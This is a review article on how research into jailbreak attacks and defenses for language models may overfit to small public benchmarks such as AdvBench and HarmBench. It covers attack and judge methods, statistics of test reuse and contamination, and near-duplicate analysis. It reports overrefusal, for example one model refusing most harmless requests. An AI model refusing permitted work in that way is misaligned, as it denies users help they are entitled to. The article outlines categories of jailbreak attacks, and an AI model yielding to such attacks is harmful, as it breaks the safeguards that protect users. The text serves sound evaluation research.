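# Overfitting to fixed harmful-behavior benchmarks in research on attacks and defenses for language models

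## The public lists of harmful requests and how attacks and defenses are scored on them

Developers train large language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud, malware or harassment. Some researchers look for ways around that training, and others try to make it harder to get around. Both groups measure progress by running their method on a fixed, published list of requests that a model should refuse and reporting how many the model carried out. Each request is called a *harmful behavior*, and the list is called a *behavior list*. Four lists appear often in this research: AdvBench, HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT. All four date from 2023 or 2024, and none has more than 520 items.

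The worry about this arrangement is that methods will overfit, meaning that they do well on the examples their makers worked with and clearly worse on new ones. This could easily happen, because papers have relied on a few hundred public requests for several years.

### Refusal, attacks and defenses

A language model is first trained to predict text from a large part of the public web, including objectionable material. At that stage it has no particular tendency to refuse requests. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual next step, which is to collect people's preferences between answers, fit a second model to those preferences, and use reinforcement learning to push the language model toward answers that the second model rates highly. If people prefer a refusal to a harmful answer, the language model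 learns to refuse. Because it learns this tendency from examples rather than a written rule, the tendency can fail on a request that looks unlike those examples.

An *attack*, or jailbreak method, is a way of changing or repeating a harmful request so that the model under attack, the *target model*, complies. People write some attacks by hand, and others come from automated search or from a second language model that rewrites the request. Some attackers can read the target model's parameters, while others can only send it queries. An attacker with no access has to develop the prompt on a different model and hope it also works on the target.

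A *defense* is anything meant to keep the model from complying under attack. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) divides defenses into model-level and system-level. Model-level defenses change the model or its standing instructions, for example through further training on attack prompts. System-level defenses leave the model unchanged and add something around it, most often a filter. One type of filter is a *guard model*, a separate classifier that reads requests or answers and flags the harmful ones, such as Meta's Llama Guard.

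Testing a defense takes more care than testing an attack. The easy way is to replay a *fixed attack set*, which consists of prompts or methods that researchers chose before looking at the defense. An *adaptive attack* is built or tuned against that particular defense. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) note in *JailbreakBench* that prompts carried over from an undefended model give only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate. Mazeika and colleagues left system-level defenses out of their large comparison partly because each would have needed its own attacks.

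### One evaluation from start to finish

Chao and colleagues write the attacker's task as a search problem. Given a harmful goal G, find a prompt P such that

JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True,

where LLM(P) is the target model's answer to P. The behavior list supplies the goals, the attack supplies the prompts and the target model supplies the answers. The *judge* (a model, a rule or a person) decides whether each answer counts as a success for the attack.

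Suppose a developer has trained a model never to give out soup recipes. A researcher writes a behavior list of ten requests, each for a different soup recipe. The researcher sends the requests unchanged, then sends versions altered by an attack. In the table, 1 marks a success for the attack. The keyword judge counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, while the content judge requires an actual recipe for the requested soup.

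| Soup | Plain request | First answer under attack | Keyword judge | Content judge | Any of five answers, content judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leek | Refusal | Recipe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tomato | Refusal | Recipe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lentil | Refusal | Refusal | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Onion | Refusal | Praise of onions | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pumpkin | Refusal | Recipe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Barley | Refusal | Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
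| Pea | Recipe | Recipe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mushroom | Refusal | Promise of a recipe, then rambling | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fish | Refusal | Refusal | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cabbage | Refusal | Recipe for bread | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Successes** | 1 of 10 | | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the number of successes divided by the number of items. Without the attack, the ASR is 1/10, or 10%. With the attack, *one-try* success is 70% under the keyword judge and 40% under the content judge. If the researcher draws five answers per soup and counts a success when any of them contains the recipe, the ASR is 80%, which is called *best-of-many* success. The 70%, 40% and 80% all come from the same model and the same attack.

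Published figures differ in these ways. Zou and colleagues made most of their commercial targets answer deterministically, but for Google's PaLM 2 they checked eight answers and counted a success if any of them complied. Both kinds of figure appear in the same results table. *GuidedBench* (2025), a review of 37 highly cited jailbreak papers, found that keyword matching was the most common way of judging answers and the most error-prone. Mazeika and colleagues found that the length at which the tester cuts off the model's answer can change a keyword-based ASR by up to 30%. They fixed the limit at 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), while JailbreakBench's default is 150.

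In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue from cases like these that ASR comparisons often do not support the conclusions people draw about which system is safer or which attack is stronger. That seems right, and it makes overfitting harder to establish, since ASR can be lower on a new list than on an old one only because the judge is stricter or the attack gets fewer tries.

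### Where the four lists came from

AdvBench is the oldest of these lists. Zou and colleagues built it to test a new automated attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). They wrote 50 harmful behaviors by hand and had a language model without safety training produce more, showing it five examples at a time. This took little effort and made the list long enough to report a percentage on, but it also made the list repetitive. Their paper gives 500 behaviors, plus 500 harmful sentences for a separate test in which the model must output the exact words. The public files later grew to 520 behaviors and 574 sentences, according to *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025), a survey. In papers, "AdvBench" nearly always refers to the 520 behaviors.

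HarmBench followed in February 2024, from a group at the University of Illinois, the Center for AI Safety, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Microsoft that included Zou. Mazeika and colleagues had counted at least nine different evaluation setups in earlier papers, with so little overlap that nobody could rank the attacks. They built a common pipeline and ran 18 attacks against 33 models and defenses. They also expanded the list beyond ordinary one-sentence requests to include requests to reproduce copyrighted works, requests about an image, and contextual requests, which come with a passage of background text.

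Papers give HarmBench's size as 200, 320 or 400, and each number is correct for some part of it. HarmBench sets aside 100 items as a validation split for development and reserves the rest for final tests. The totals and the validation column below come from the HarmBench paper, and the test column is the total minus the validation count.

| Kind of item | All | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
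| Standard | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| Contextual | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Copyright | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| *All text items* | *400* | *80* | *320* |
| With an image | 110 | 20 | 90 |
| Total | 510 | 100 | 410 |

A HarmBench count of 200 refers to the standard items, 400 to all items without an image, and 320 to the text items in the test split. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) lists HarmBench at 300 samples, which matches no official split. The paper may have combined the standard and contextual items, which total 300, and left out the copyright items because they need a separate judge.

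Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, ETH Zurich, EPFL and Sony AI released JailbreakBench in spring 2024. Chao and colleagues created it because some papers withheld their attack prompts or calculated costs in incompatible ways. It includes a public archive of attack prompts, a leaderboard, and a list of 100 harmful behaviors in ten categories drawn from OpenAI's usage policies. The list pairs each behavior with a harmless one on the same topic to detect *overrefusal*, the refusal of harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything has a perfect attack success rate (ASR) of zero. Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, was among the hardest to attack in HarmBench's comparison, but Chao and colleagues found that its 7-billion-parameter version refused more than 60% of the harmless requests.

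Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, had a different complaint. The group, at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, tried to reproduce an attack with a published success rate of 43% against GPT-4 and got answers that were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They therefore wrote or collected 313 requests with checkable answers, in six categories that the major providers all prohibit, and scored each answer by how useful it would be to the person asking:

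score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

"Refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two are ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The rambling answer about mushroom soup, which was not a refusal, might get 0 for specific and 0.5 for convincing, for a score of 0.25. HarmBench's rule is looser on this point, because an answer counts in full if the model clearly tried, even if its code contains errors. Mazeika and colleagues wanted to separate a model's willingness from its competence, whereas Souly and colleagues wanted to know what an attacker would get. Both aims are reasonable, but the same attack can look much stronger under one scoring rule than under the other.

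The four lists are also related. HarmBench's standard items are modeled on AdvBench and on a 2023 competition that Mazeika helped run. JailbreakBench reports that 18% of its items come from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench or that competition. About 10% of StrongREJECT comes from AdvBench. Testing an attack or defense on all four lists therefore amounts to fewer than four independent tests.

### How much rests on them

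Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, counted more than 5,700 papers on Google Scholar that cite these four lists or two further derivatives, SG-Bench and SORRY-Bench. The number that ran experiments on them must be smaller, since some papers only cite them. The lists are still in use; for example, *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (August 2026) uses a 50-item subset of AdvBench for most of its experiments, all 520 items for one analysis, and JailbreakBench as a further check.

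Researchers often test on small subsets of the public lists. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, found papers that used 40, 50, 100 or 159 items, often with little or no explanation of how the items were chosen. They also point out that leading AI companies, which have large internal test sets, still report results on the public lists so that outsiders can compare them. Souly and colleagues wrote that their own list of 313 prompts is too short to be a stand-alone, definitive measure of a model's robustness, and Zou and colleagues expected that their list, AdvBench, might need adjusting as developers changed what they prohibit.

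### Three complaints that people run together

Critics who say that the field has overfitted to these lists can mean quite different things, and the remedies differ too.

One complaint is *contamination*, which means that the items, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data. A model may have learned to refuse the listed requests during refusal training while still complying with similar requests that aren't on the list. This makes it look safer than it is. Contamination can easily happen by accident because, as *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) notes, the most widely used jailbreak benchmarks publish both their prompts and their judges. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) describes an experiment that used AdvBench to train a more resistant model and kept JailbreakBench and another list, MaliciousInstruct, for testing. But 18 of JailbreakBench's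 100 items come from AdvBench. Unless the overlapping items were removed, the model was trained on nearly a fifth of one of its two test sets.

*Test-set reuse* can inflate scores even when no test items leak into training. Suppose a researcher tries thirty versions of an attack on the same ten requests and publishes the one that scored best. Some of that version's lead is luck with those particular requests, and it will shrink on ten others. Selecting the best version in this way makes both attacks and defenses look more effective than they are. Mazeika and colleagues tried to prevent this by forbidding anyone to tune on the test items or on rewordings of them. They also supplied a second judge for use during development, since several earlier attacks had consulted the same judge that later scored them. Chao and colleagues likewise bar submissions from using JailbreakBench's official judge.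 These rules depend on researchers' honesty, because the test items are public and nobody can check who used them during development.

The remaining complaint is about coverage. The list holds ten requests for soup recipes, but the developer also cares about stews, requests in Portuguese, and a cook who works up to the recipe over twenty messages. Beyer and colleagues describe the common lists as mostly short, single-message requests in English, with repetitive structure. The resulting error can go in either direction, because a model may do better or worse on whatever the list leaves out. Writing ten new soup requests and keeping them private would address the other two complaints, but it wouldn't improve coverage.

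In the first AdvBench experiments, Zou and colleagues tuned a single attack on 25 behaviors and then tested it on a *held-out set* of 100 others that played no part in the tuning. Against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the attack succeeded on 88% of the 25 and 84% of the 100. This is good evidence that the attack was not merely overfitted to the original 25. But all 125 behaviors came from the same machine-extended list, so the 84% estimates the attack's success only on requests like those in AdvBench.

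## What statistical theory says about reusing a small fixed test

An attack success rate (ASR) of 60% on AdvBench describes 520 particular requests, but people read it as describing harmful requests in general. Overfitting to a benchmark is a gap between the score on the benchmark's requests and the probability of success over the requests one cares about. Some of the gap follows arithmetically from the number of requests in the benchmark and the number of methods a researcher tried on them.

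### The score and the quantity behind it

Chouldechova and colleagues take their framework from measurement theory in the social sciences. They argue that an ASR measures something definite only once the researcher has fixed three things. One is a goal distribution, D, meaning the range of harmful requests that matter and how often each comes up. Another is a success criterion, s, which equals 1 for an answer that really is harmful and 0 otherwise. The rest they call conditions, such as what the attacker can see and how the target model is configured. If L is the target model and τ is an attack that turns a request P into a new prompt, the quantity of interest is

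α = probability that s(L(τ(P)); P) = 1, for a request P drawn at random from D.

Nobody can observe α. Researchers put a behavior list in place of D and a judge J in place of s, and compute

ASR = (1/n) × the sum of J(L(τ(Pᵢ)); Pᵢ) over the n requests on the list.

The ASR estimates α as the survival rate in a drug trial estimates survival among patients in general. Chouldechova and colleagues complain that jailbreak studies often use the list and the judge without first stating what either is meant to represent.

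It helps to add one more quantity. Let α_list be the success probability over all the requests that the makers of the list might have written by the same method. Then, leaving aside mistakes by the judge,

ASR − α = (ASR − α_list) + (α_list − α).

The second bracket is the error from poor coverage. The first bracket has three sources, which the table separates.

| Part of the gap | Where it comes from | Effect on ASR | What reduces it |
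|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | Luck in which requests ended up on the list | Up or down | More independent items |
| Selection | Choosing a method by its score on the list | Up for attacks, down for defenses | New items from the same source |
| Contamination | Listed items in the target model's training data | Usually down | Items the developer has not seen |
| Poor coverage | A list unlike the requests that matter | Up or down | A different kind of list |

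Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of poor coverage. A large comparison of jailbreak attacks by Chu and colleagues used 160 requests, and the models complied with 31% to 52% of them without any attack. Ten of the requests were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues compared these ten with the policy probably in force at the time and judged that complying would clearly break it in one case, arguably in seven, and not at all in two. The high ASR that Chu and colleagues reported for that category is therefore weak evidence about safety. Comparing categories is also risky, because one may contain much easier requests than another.

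### Sampling error

Suppose an attack truly succeeds on half of all requests of the kind on the list. Its score will still vary with the particular requests. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the true success rate and n the number of independent items. At p = 50% this gives about 4 points either way for 520 items and 14 points for the 50-item subsets that some papers use.

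This margin of error assumes that the requests are independent. If ten requests are rewordings of one another, a model that refuses one will probably refuse the other nine, so the ten provide little more information than one. If a 520-item list had only 207 distinct requests because of near-duplicates, the margin would be about 7 percentage points rather than 4.

Comparisons are noisier than single scores. If two attacks were tested on separate sets of 100 requests, their scores would need to differ by about 14 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Researchers can detect smaller differences by testing both attacks on the same requests and comparing only the requests where the results differ. Suppose attack A alone succeeds on 12 of 100 requests, attack B alone succeeds on 3, both succeed on 45 and neither succeeds on 40. The scores are 57% and 48%. A test that treats them as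 separate samples shows no significant difference, while a paired test on the 15 disagreements gives a p-value of about 0.035. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two attacks were equally good, and researchers conventionally call anything below 0.05 significant. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, recommend paired tests for machine-learning competitions because competing entries tend to fail on the same items.

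Beyer and colleagues examined a prominent claim that is affected by sampling error. In 2024 researchers at OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o1 refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones than existing models. Their public evidence came from StrongREJECT and from XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that look harmful. Beyer and colleagues estimated the underlying counts from a published graph and compared o1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

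| Test | o1 correct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet correct | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, automated judge | 274 of 313 (87.5%) | 247 of 313 (78.9%) | 0.004 |
| XSTest | 232 of 250 (92.8%) | 222 of 250 (88.8%) | 0.12 |
| StrongREJECT, human check | 92% | 90% | 0.38 |

Only the difference on StrongREJECT is statistically significant, so the two public tests do not establish an improvement on both. o1's lead on StrongREJECT also mostly disappears when people check the answers, because the automated judge graded Claude more harshly than o1. Beyer and colleagues still accept the original conclusion, but only because OpenAI's larger internal test sets also supported it.

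One weakness of their re-analysis is that it treats the two models' results as separate samples, even though both models answered the same prompts. A paired test on XSTest would be significant if the models disagreed on 20 or fewer of the 250 prompts, but a graph of totals doesn't show how many they disagreed on. Publishing the result for every prompt would settle such questions with almost no extra work.

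### Picking the best of many variants

The margins above apply to a method that researchers chose before looking at the list. In practice, they try several versions and report the best.

If a researcher tests 20 variants of an attack on the same 100 requests, and every variant has a true success rate of 50%, each score varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the variants' errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best-scoring variant therefore appears to succeed about 59% of the time, 9 points above its true rate. Likewise, the best-scoring of 20 equally good defenses looks 9 points safer than it is.

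| Independent items | 95% margin, one method | Inflation, best of 5 | Best of 20 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.9 | 8.2 | 13.2 | 17.7 |
| 100 | 9.8 | 5.8 | 9.3 | 12.5 |
| 207 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 8.7 |
| 520 | 4.3 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 5.5 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

All figures are in percentage points, for a true rate of 50%. The number of test items matters far more than the number of variants. Going from 20 variants to 100 increases the inflation by only about a third, while going from 100 items to 10,000 cuts it by a factor of ten. In general, the inflation grows like √(log k / n) for k variants and n items.

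Chouldechova and colleagues make the same point in their notation. Some papers report the highest average that any attack variant reached on the requests used to choose it. Others choose a variant on one set of requests and report its average on another. Both groups call the result an ASR, but the first figure tends to be higher even when the attacks are identical.

Real variants are rarely independent, so the table overstates the inflation. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers in pairs and measured how often both were right or both wrong on the same image. This happened 85% of the time on average, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes had been unrelated. If the 20 attack variants agreed that often, the inflation on 100 items would fall from 9 points to about 5. The inflation also falls if one variant is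 really better than the rest, because the top score then partly reflects a real difference.

Mania and colleagues also calculated how many models could be reliably tested on ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photographs. Even without accounting for similarity between models, 50,000 test images were enough for about 257,000 models, with a 95% chance that every score would be within one percentage point of the truth. This assumes that nobody chose the models by looking at the test results. For a list of 100 requests and a true rate of 50%, the same calculation allows only one model, even with a tolerance of ten points.

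### When each try depends on the last score

Researchers usually test one variant, look at the score, change something and test again, rather than writing all 20 variants in advance. Statisticians call this *adaptive* reuse of the test set. In the worst case, the error is much larger because it grows like √(k/n) instead of √(log k / n), where k is the number of variants and n is the number of test prompts.

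Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how this happens with a simulation. They gave each data point 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so that no method could predict labels with better than 50% accuracy, and split the data into a training set and a test set of 10,000 points each. Their simulated analyst kept attributes that seemed to correlate with the label in both sets and combined the 500 best into a simple classifier, which had a measured accuracy of over 63% on the same test set. The measured accuracy was too high because each attribute had been kept partly for its chance correlation with the label in the test set, and the classifier combined 500 of these correlations.

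Blum and Hardt designed a cruder version for competition leaderboards. Without looking at the data, a contestant submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that scored better than chance, and submits their majority vote. This final entry climbs the leaderboard even though the contestant has learned nothing about the task.

Both papers propose ways to limit what the test set reveals. Under the method of Dwork and colleagues, an analyst who gets similar results on the training and test sets learns only that they are similar. If the results differ, the analyst gets the test result with random noise added, but only a limited number of times. Blum and Hardt's Ladder publishes a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Its error grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, even if contestants try to exploit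 it. When Blum and Hardt reran a real competition with 1,785 submissions under the Ladder, the top of the ranking barely changed.

The Ladder also suggests why ordinary reuse often does little harm. A researcher who ignores small differences and asks only whether a new version clearly beats the old one is roughly following the Ladder's rule by hand.

Neither remedy can protect AdvBench or the other public lists, because both need someone to keep the test data and control what others learn from it. Anyone can download a behavior list, run a method on it any number of times and read every answer, whereas the contestants in Blum and Hardt's competition had only a single number to work from.

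Tuning an attack on a benchmark's requests is not always overfitting. Many attacks search for a separate prompt for each request, sometimes over hundreds of steps. An attacker with a new request could run the same search, so the search is part of the method and its success on the benchmark is a fair measurement. The risk of overfitting comes from choices that are reused across requests, such as the search settings, the wording of a template or the instructions to a model that rewrites requests.

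### What happened when researchers built new tests

Theory gives the worst case. To measure the effect of years of reuse in practice, several groups collected new test items using the original procedure and tested existing models on them.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark. Researchers had tuned models on both benchmarks for almost a decade. The new sets came from the same image sources, and the annotators followed the original instructions. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model dropped from 83% to 72%. At the time, a loss of that size equaled about five years of progress.

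Recht and colleagues argued that most of this drop was not due to overfitting. If tuning on the old test images had caused it, later models should have lost the most, because they had benefited from more years of tuning. Instead, they lost slightly less. AlexNet, from 2012, dropped by 12.5 points, and the best model in the comparison dropped by 10.7. The ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder, and they could recover almost exactly the old scores by keeping only the easiest images from their pool.

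Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later explained much of that extra difficulty. Recht and colleagues had tried to match old and new images on how readily human annotators accepted their labels. That measure is noisy, and an image chosen for its high score on a noisy measure is usually a bit worse than its score, just as the best-scoring of 20 attack variants is usually a bit worse than its score. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this, only about 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Researchers who write new harmful requests to test for overfitting face the same problem, because a change in ASR may only mean that the new requests are easier or harder to refuse.

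Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, avoids that problem. It randomly splits each test set in two, shows contestants their scores on one part during the contest, and uses the other part once at the end. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores across 120 competitions. They found little sign of overfitting, even in contests with up to 35,000 submissions. The gaps for the highest-ranked entries were slightly larger than chance would predict, but typically under one percentage point.

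Contamination was a bigger problem for language models. GSM8k is a public set of school arithmetic problems. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style, called GSM1k. Annotators shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. People also solved slightly more of the new problems than the old ones in a fixed time. Yet some models, including most of the Phi and Mistral families, did up to 8% worse on the new set. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old problems tended to show larger drops, as would be expected if they had partly memorized those problems.

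The strongest models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these models had learned to solve such problems in general, so having seen the old ones made little difference. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model that was overfitted and lost 6%, still solved more than half of the new problems.

Beyer and colleagues also cite *ImageNot* by Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in which improvements in model design carried over to a dataset made to contrast with ImageNet, and the ranking stayed the same. In most of these studies, the rankings were more reliable than the scores. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper, calls the lack of overfitting on ImageNet and Kaggle a deep surprise. Even in ordinary machine learning, however, *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025)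 found that choosing a model's settings by their validation scores did some harm in about 40% of tuning runs.

### Whether this reassurance extends to attacks and defenses

The first reason to doubt this is AdvBench's small size. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), a paper on estimating overfitting, notes that machine learning test sets usually have at least 10,000 items, which keeps ordinary sampling error small. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive overfitting. AdvBench has about a twentieth as many items.

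In the Kaggle study, five of the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy had unusually large gaps between scores on the visible and final test sets. One had a faulty split. The other four had very little test data: in two the final test set held 100 and 209 items, in another the visible set held 90, and the last had about 4,000 items from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues did not count these as adaptive overfitting, partly because the gap shrank among the very best entries. The study therefore doesn't prove that people overfit small tests, but its reassuring results come from large ones, and every behavior list is small enough that it would belong with the exceptions.

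*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* points to theoretical work showing that reuse also does less damage when each item has many possible answers. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, but an attack can only succeed or fail, so attack benchmarks probably benefit less from this effect.

A more basic difference is that in security, attackers choose the inputs. They look for requests and phrasings that work, and then use those. α is an average over D, and the image studies could treat D as fixed because nobody was choosing photographs to fool the classifier. Suppose 2% of the soup requests drawn from D are written as menus, and a model complies with all of those and refuses the rest. Its measured failure rate is 2%. Once people find out about menus, most requests from people who want soup recipes will be menus, and the failure rate in use will be far higher. Drawing more test items from D would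 not fix this, because the original estimate was already accurate for D.

Rankings of image classifiers on ordinary photographs held up well, but Beyer and colleagues recall that defenses against deliberately altered images often failed soon after publication, when other researchers attacked them directly. Both findings concern the same kind of models in the same years.

Stable rankings are also less useful here. Someone choosing between two image classifiers mainly needs to know which is better, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how often it will fail. The ImageNet scores were off by 11 points or more, although the ranking barely changed. The reassurance probably applies best to comparisons between attacks on one unchanging target model, where nobody adjusts the requests in response. It applies least to a claim that a defense is secure.

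### The case for small lists

Beyer and colleagues want larger lists, but they also present the case against them. The main argument is that testing on larger lists takes too much computation. At its default settings, the automated attack GCG needs about 256,000 forward passes (single runs of the model's calculation) per request, or more than 130 million for all of AdvBench. PAIR, an attack that uses a second model to rewrite requests, takes less computation but can still need 60,000 passes per request. If reviewers insisted on thousands of requests, many university groups couldn't take part.

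Small samples are also enough when the effect is large. Beyer and colleagues give the example of attacks designed for particular models, which reached very high success rates on 50 requests. If an attack succeeds on all 50 requests, its true success rate on similar requests is very likely above 93%.

However, 50 requests are too few to show that a defense is nearly perfect, even though they can be enough to show that it is broken. By the same arithmetic, if an attack fails on all 50, its true success rate could still be as high as 7%. If it fails on 520 independent requests, the limit is 0.7%, and getting the limit below 0.1% would take about 3,700 requests without a success.

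Beyer and colleagues also note that 100 carefully chosen questions can predict a model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark with over 15,000 questions. Small subsets help only if someone chooses them with similar care and everyone uses the same ones, whereas jailbreak papers use ad hoc subsets. A small subset is also easier to overfit if researchers keep tuning on it. Beyer and colleagues finally argue that machine learning has often advanced despite flawed benchmarks. This is true, but most of their examples come from areas without an opponent.

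As a compromise, they propose that every new dataset include a small fixed subset for development, along with the full set for the main results. Researchers could then try out ideas with little compute, and the 9 points gained by picking the best of 20 variants on 100 requests would mostly disappear when they ran the winner on requests they hadn't used to choose it. They also warn that reviewers might start to accept results on the small subset as good enough, and then few people would run the full set.

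## What inspection of the lists and of training data shows

The margin of error on an AdvBench score depends on how many of AdvBench's 520 requests are substantially different from one another. Anyone can check this by reading the list or comparing its items with a program, without running a target model. Comparing a list with a model's training set in the same way can show whether the model was trained on requests from the list.

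### Counting near-duplicates

Exact copies are easy to find, but most repetition in a behavior list consists of rewordings. Golchin and Wetter looked for it with sentence embeddings, in AdvBench and in HarmBench's 200 standard behaviors. An embedding model turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and its developers train it so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. If u and v are the embeddings of two sentences, their cosine similarity is

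similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which equals 1 when u and v point in the same direction. With only two numbers per sentence, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96.

An item then counts as unique if its similarity to every other item is below a threshold the researcher picks. The remaining items form groups of duplicates, and Golchin and Wetter kept one item from each group. For comparison, they ran the same procedure on random samples of the same size as each list, drawn from GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems. The sizes have to match because each item in a longer list has more chances of a near match. A list of 520 items has 134,940 pairs, while a list of 200 has only 19,900.

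At a similarity threshold of 0.95, over 45% of the items in AdvBench had a near-duplicate in the list, and over 11% still had one at 0.99. At 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94% of the arithmetic problems. HarmBench was much less repetitive, with 16% duplicates at 0.85, compared with 3.5% in the arithmetic sample.

For their later experiments, Golchin and Wetter merged duplicates at a threshold of 0.9, which left 207 AdvBench items and all 200 HarmBench items. The HarmBench figure can only be right if every near-duplicate pair in HarmBench scores between 0.85 and 0.9, which is possible but a little surprising.

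There is no single correct threshold, and the results change a lot with the choice. *Fine-T2I* (2026), a collection of prompts for image generators, used the same embedding model with a threshold of 0.8, which would merge even more of AdvBench. The results also depend on the embedding model. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) warns that texts about computer security tend to get high similarity scores by default, partly because shared vocabulary can raise the scores even when the content differs. AdvBench items also share vocabulary, and often their opening words. Golchin and Wetter picked their embedding model partly to limit this problem, but all their counts come from that one model. Arithmetic problems are also longer and more varied in form than one-sentence requests, so repeated requests probably don't explain all of the gap between 11% and 94%.

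Other counts support the general finding. *Exploring Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs through Intent Concealment and Diversion* (2025) reports that 24 of 500 AdvBench entries ask how to make a bomb. That project removed repetitive entries from its data using file compression instead of embeddings, because two texts that compress much better together than separately probably repeat each other. *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) kept 317 of the 520 items after filtering for both quality and duplication. AdvBench seems to contain between 200 and 350 distinct requests.

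The effect of the repetition on scores is less clear. Golchin and Wetter argue that it can make models look safer than they are. According to *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, duplicates don't change the expected average and only make the margin of error too small. In one of the framework's sets, 38 of 200 queries were redundant by a measure of character overlap, which made the margin too small by a factor of 1.11.

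That reasoning holds if the repeated requests are typical of the list. If models refuse bomb requests more reliably than other requests, the 24 bomb requests will lower the attack success rate (ASR), though by no more than about five points. The effect can be larger in small subsets. A random 50-item subset of AdvBench will contain two or three bomb requests on average, but some subsets will contain more by chance.

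### Alarm words

Golchin and Wetter also looked at the 40 most frequent words, two-word phrases and three-word phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench combined, leaving out function words and instructions such as "write". Many signal bad intent, either on their own, like "steal", or only in context, like "tutorial" or "without getting caught", whose three words are harmless individually. Golchin and Wetter call these *triggering cues* and argue that even unskilled attackers rarely write so bluntly, because blunt wording easily sets off a model's safety training.

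These counts describe AdvBench more than HarmBench, since AdvBench supplied 520 of the 720 items. They also overlap with the finding about duplicates, because repeating one request can make its phrases frequent. The claim about real attackers is plausible, but Golchin and Wetter base it on how the security literature defines an attack, not on a sample of what malicious users type. Some people who want harmful help surely ask for it bluntly.

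Blunt wording in a behavior list is also useful because it gives the judge a clear goal to score against, and the attack can disguise the request. If an attack rewrites the whole request, the original wording hardly matters. It matters more when researchers send the requests unchanged, or when an attack only adds text around them. A model or guard model could then score well by recognizing a few dozen phrases, and only experiments with reworded requests can show whether models do this.

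### Requests that may not be harmful

Answering some of the listed requests would do no harm. Chouldechova and colleagues found only one clear policy violation among the ten requests about political activities in the list by Chu and colleagues, and their notes on individual items explain why. Many of the requests begin with "Can you", so a model can reasonably take them as questions about its abilities and answer "yes" without breaking any rule. Several don't name a campaign, a policy or a group of voters. When one of these asked for persuasive phone scripts, Meta's Llama 3 produced a generic greeting with blanks for the candidate's name and district. Another leaves out the word "political", and Llama 3 treated it as a marketing request. Llama 3 refused the one request that would clearly break the policy.

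The borderline cases often depend on whether general advice "facilitates", in the wording of OpenAI's policy at the time, a banned activity. OpenAI has since changed that policy several times, so an item can become acceptable or unacceptable without anyone editing the list.

The adult content category in the same list includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps. In this category and some others, models complied with 80% to 94% of the requests without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues classified only the ten political requests one by one, so the share of doubtful items among all 160 is unknown.

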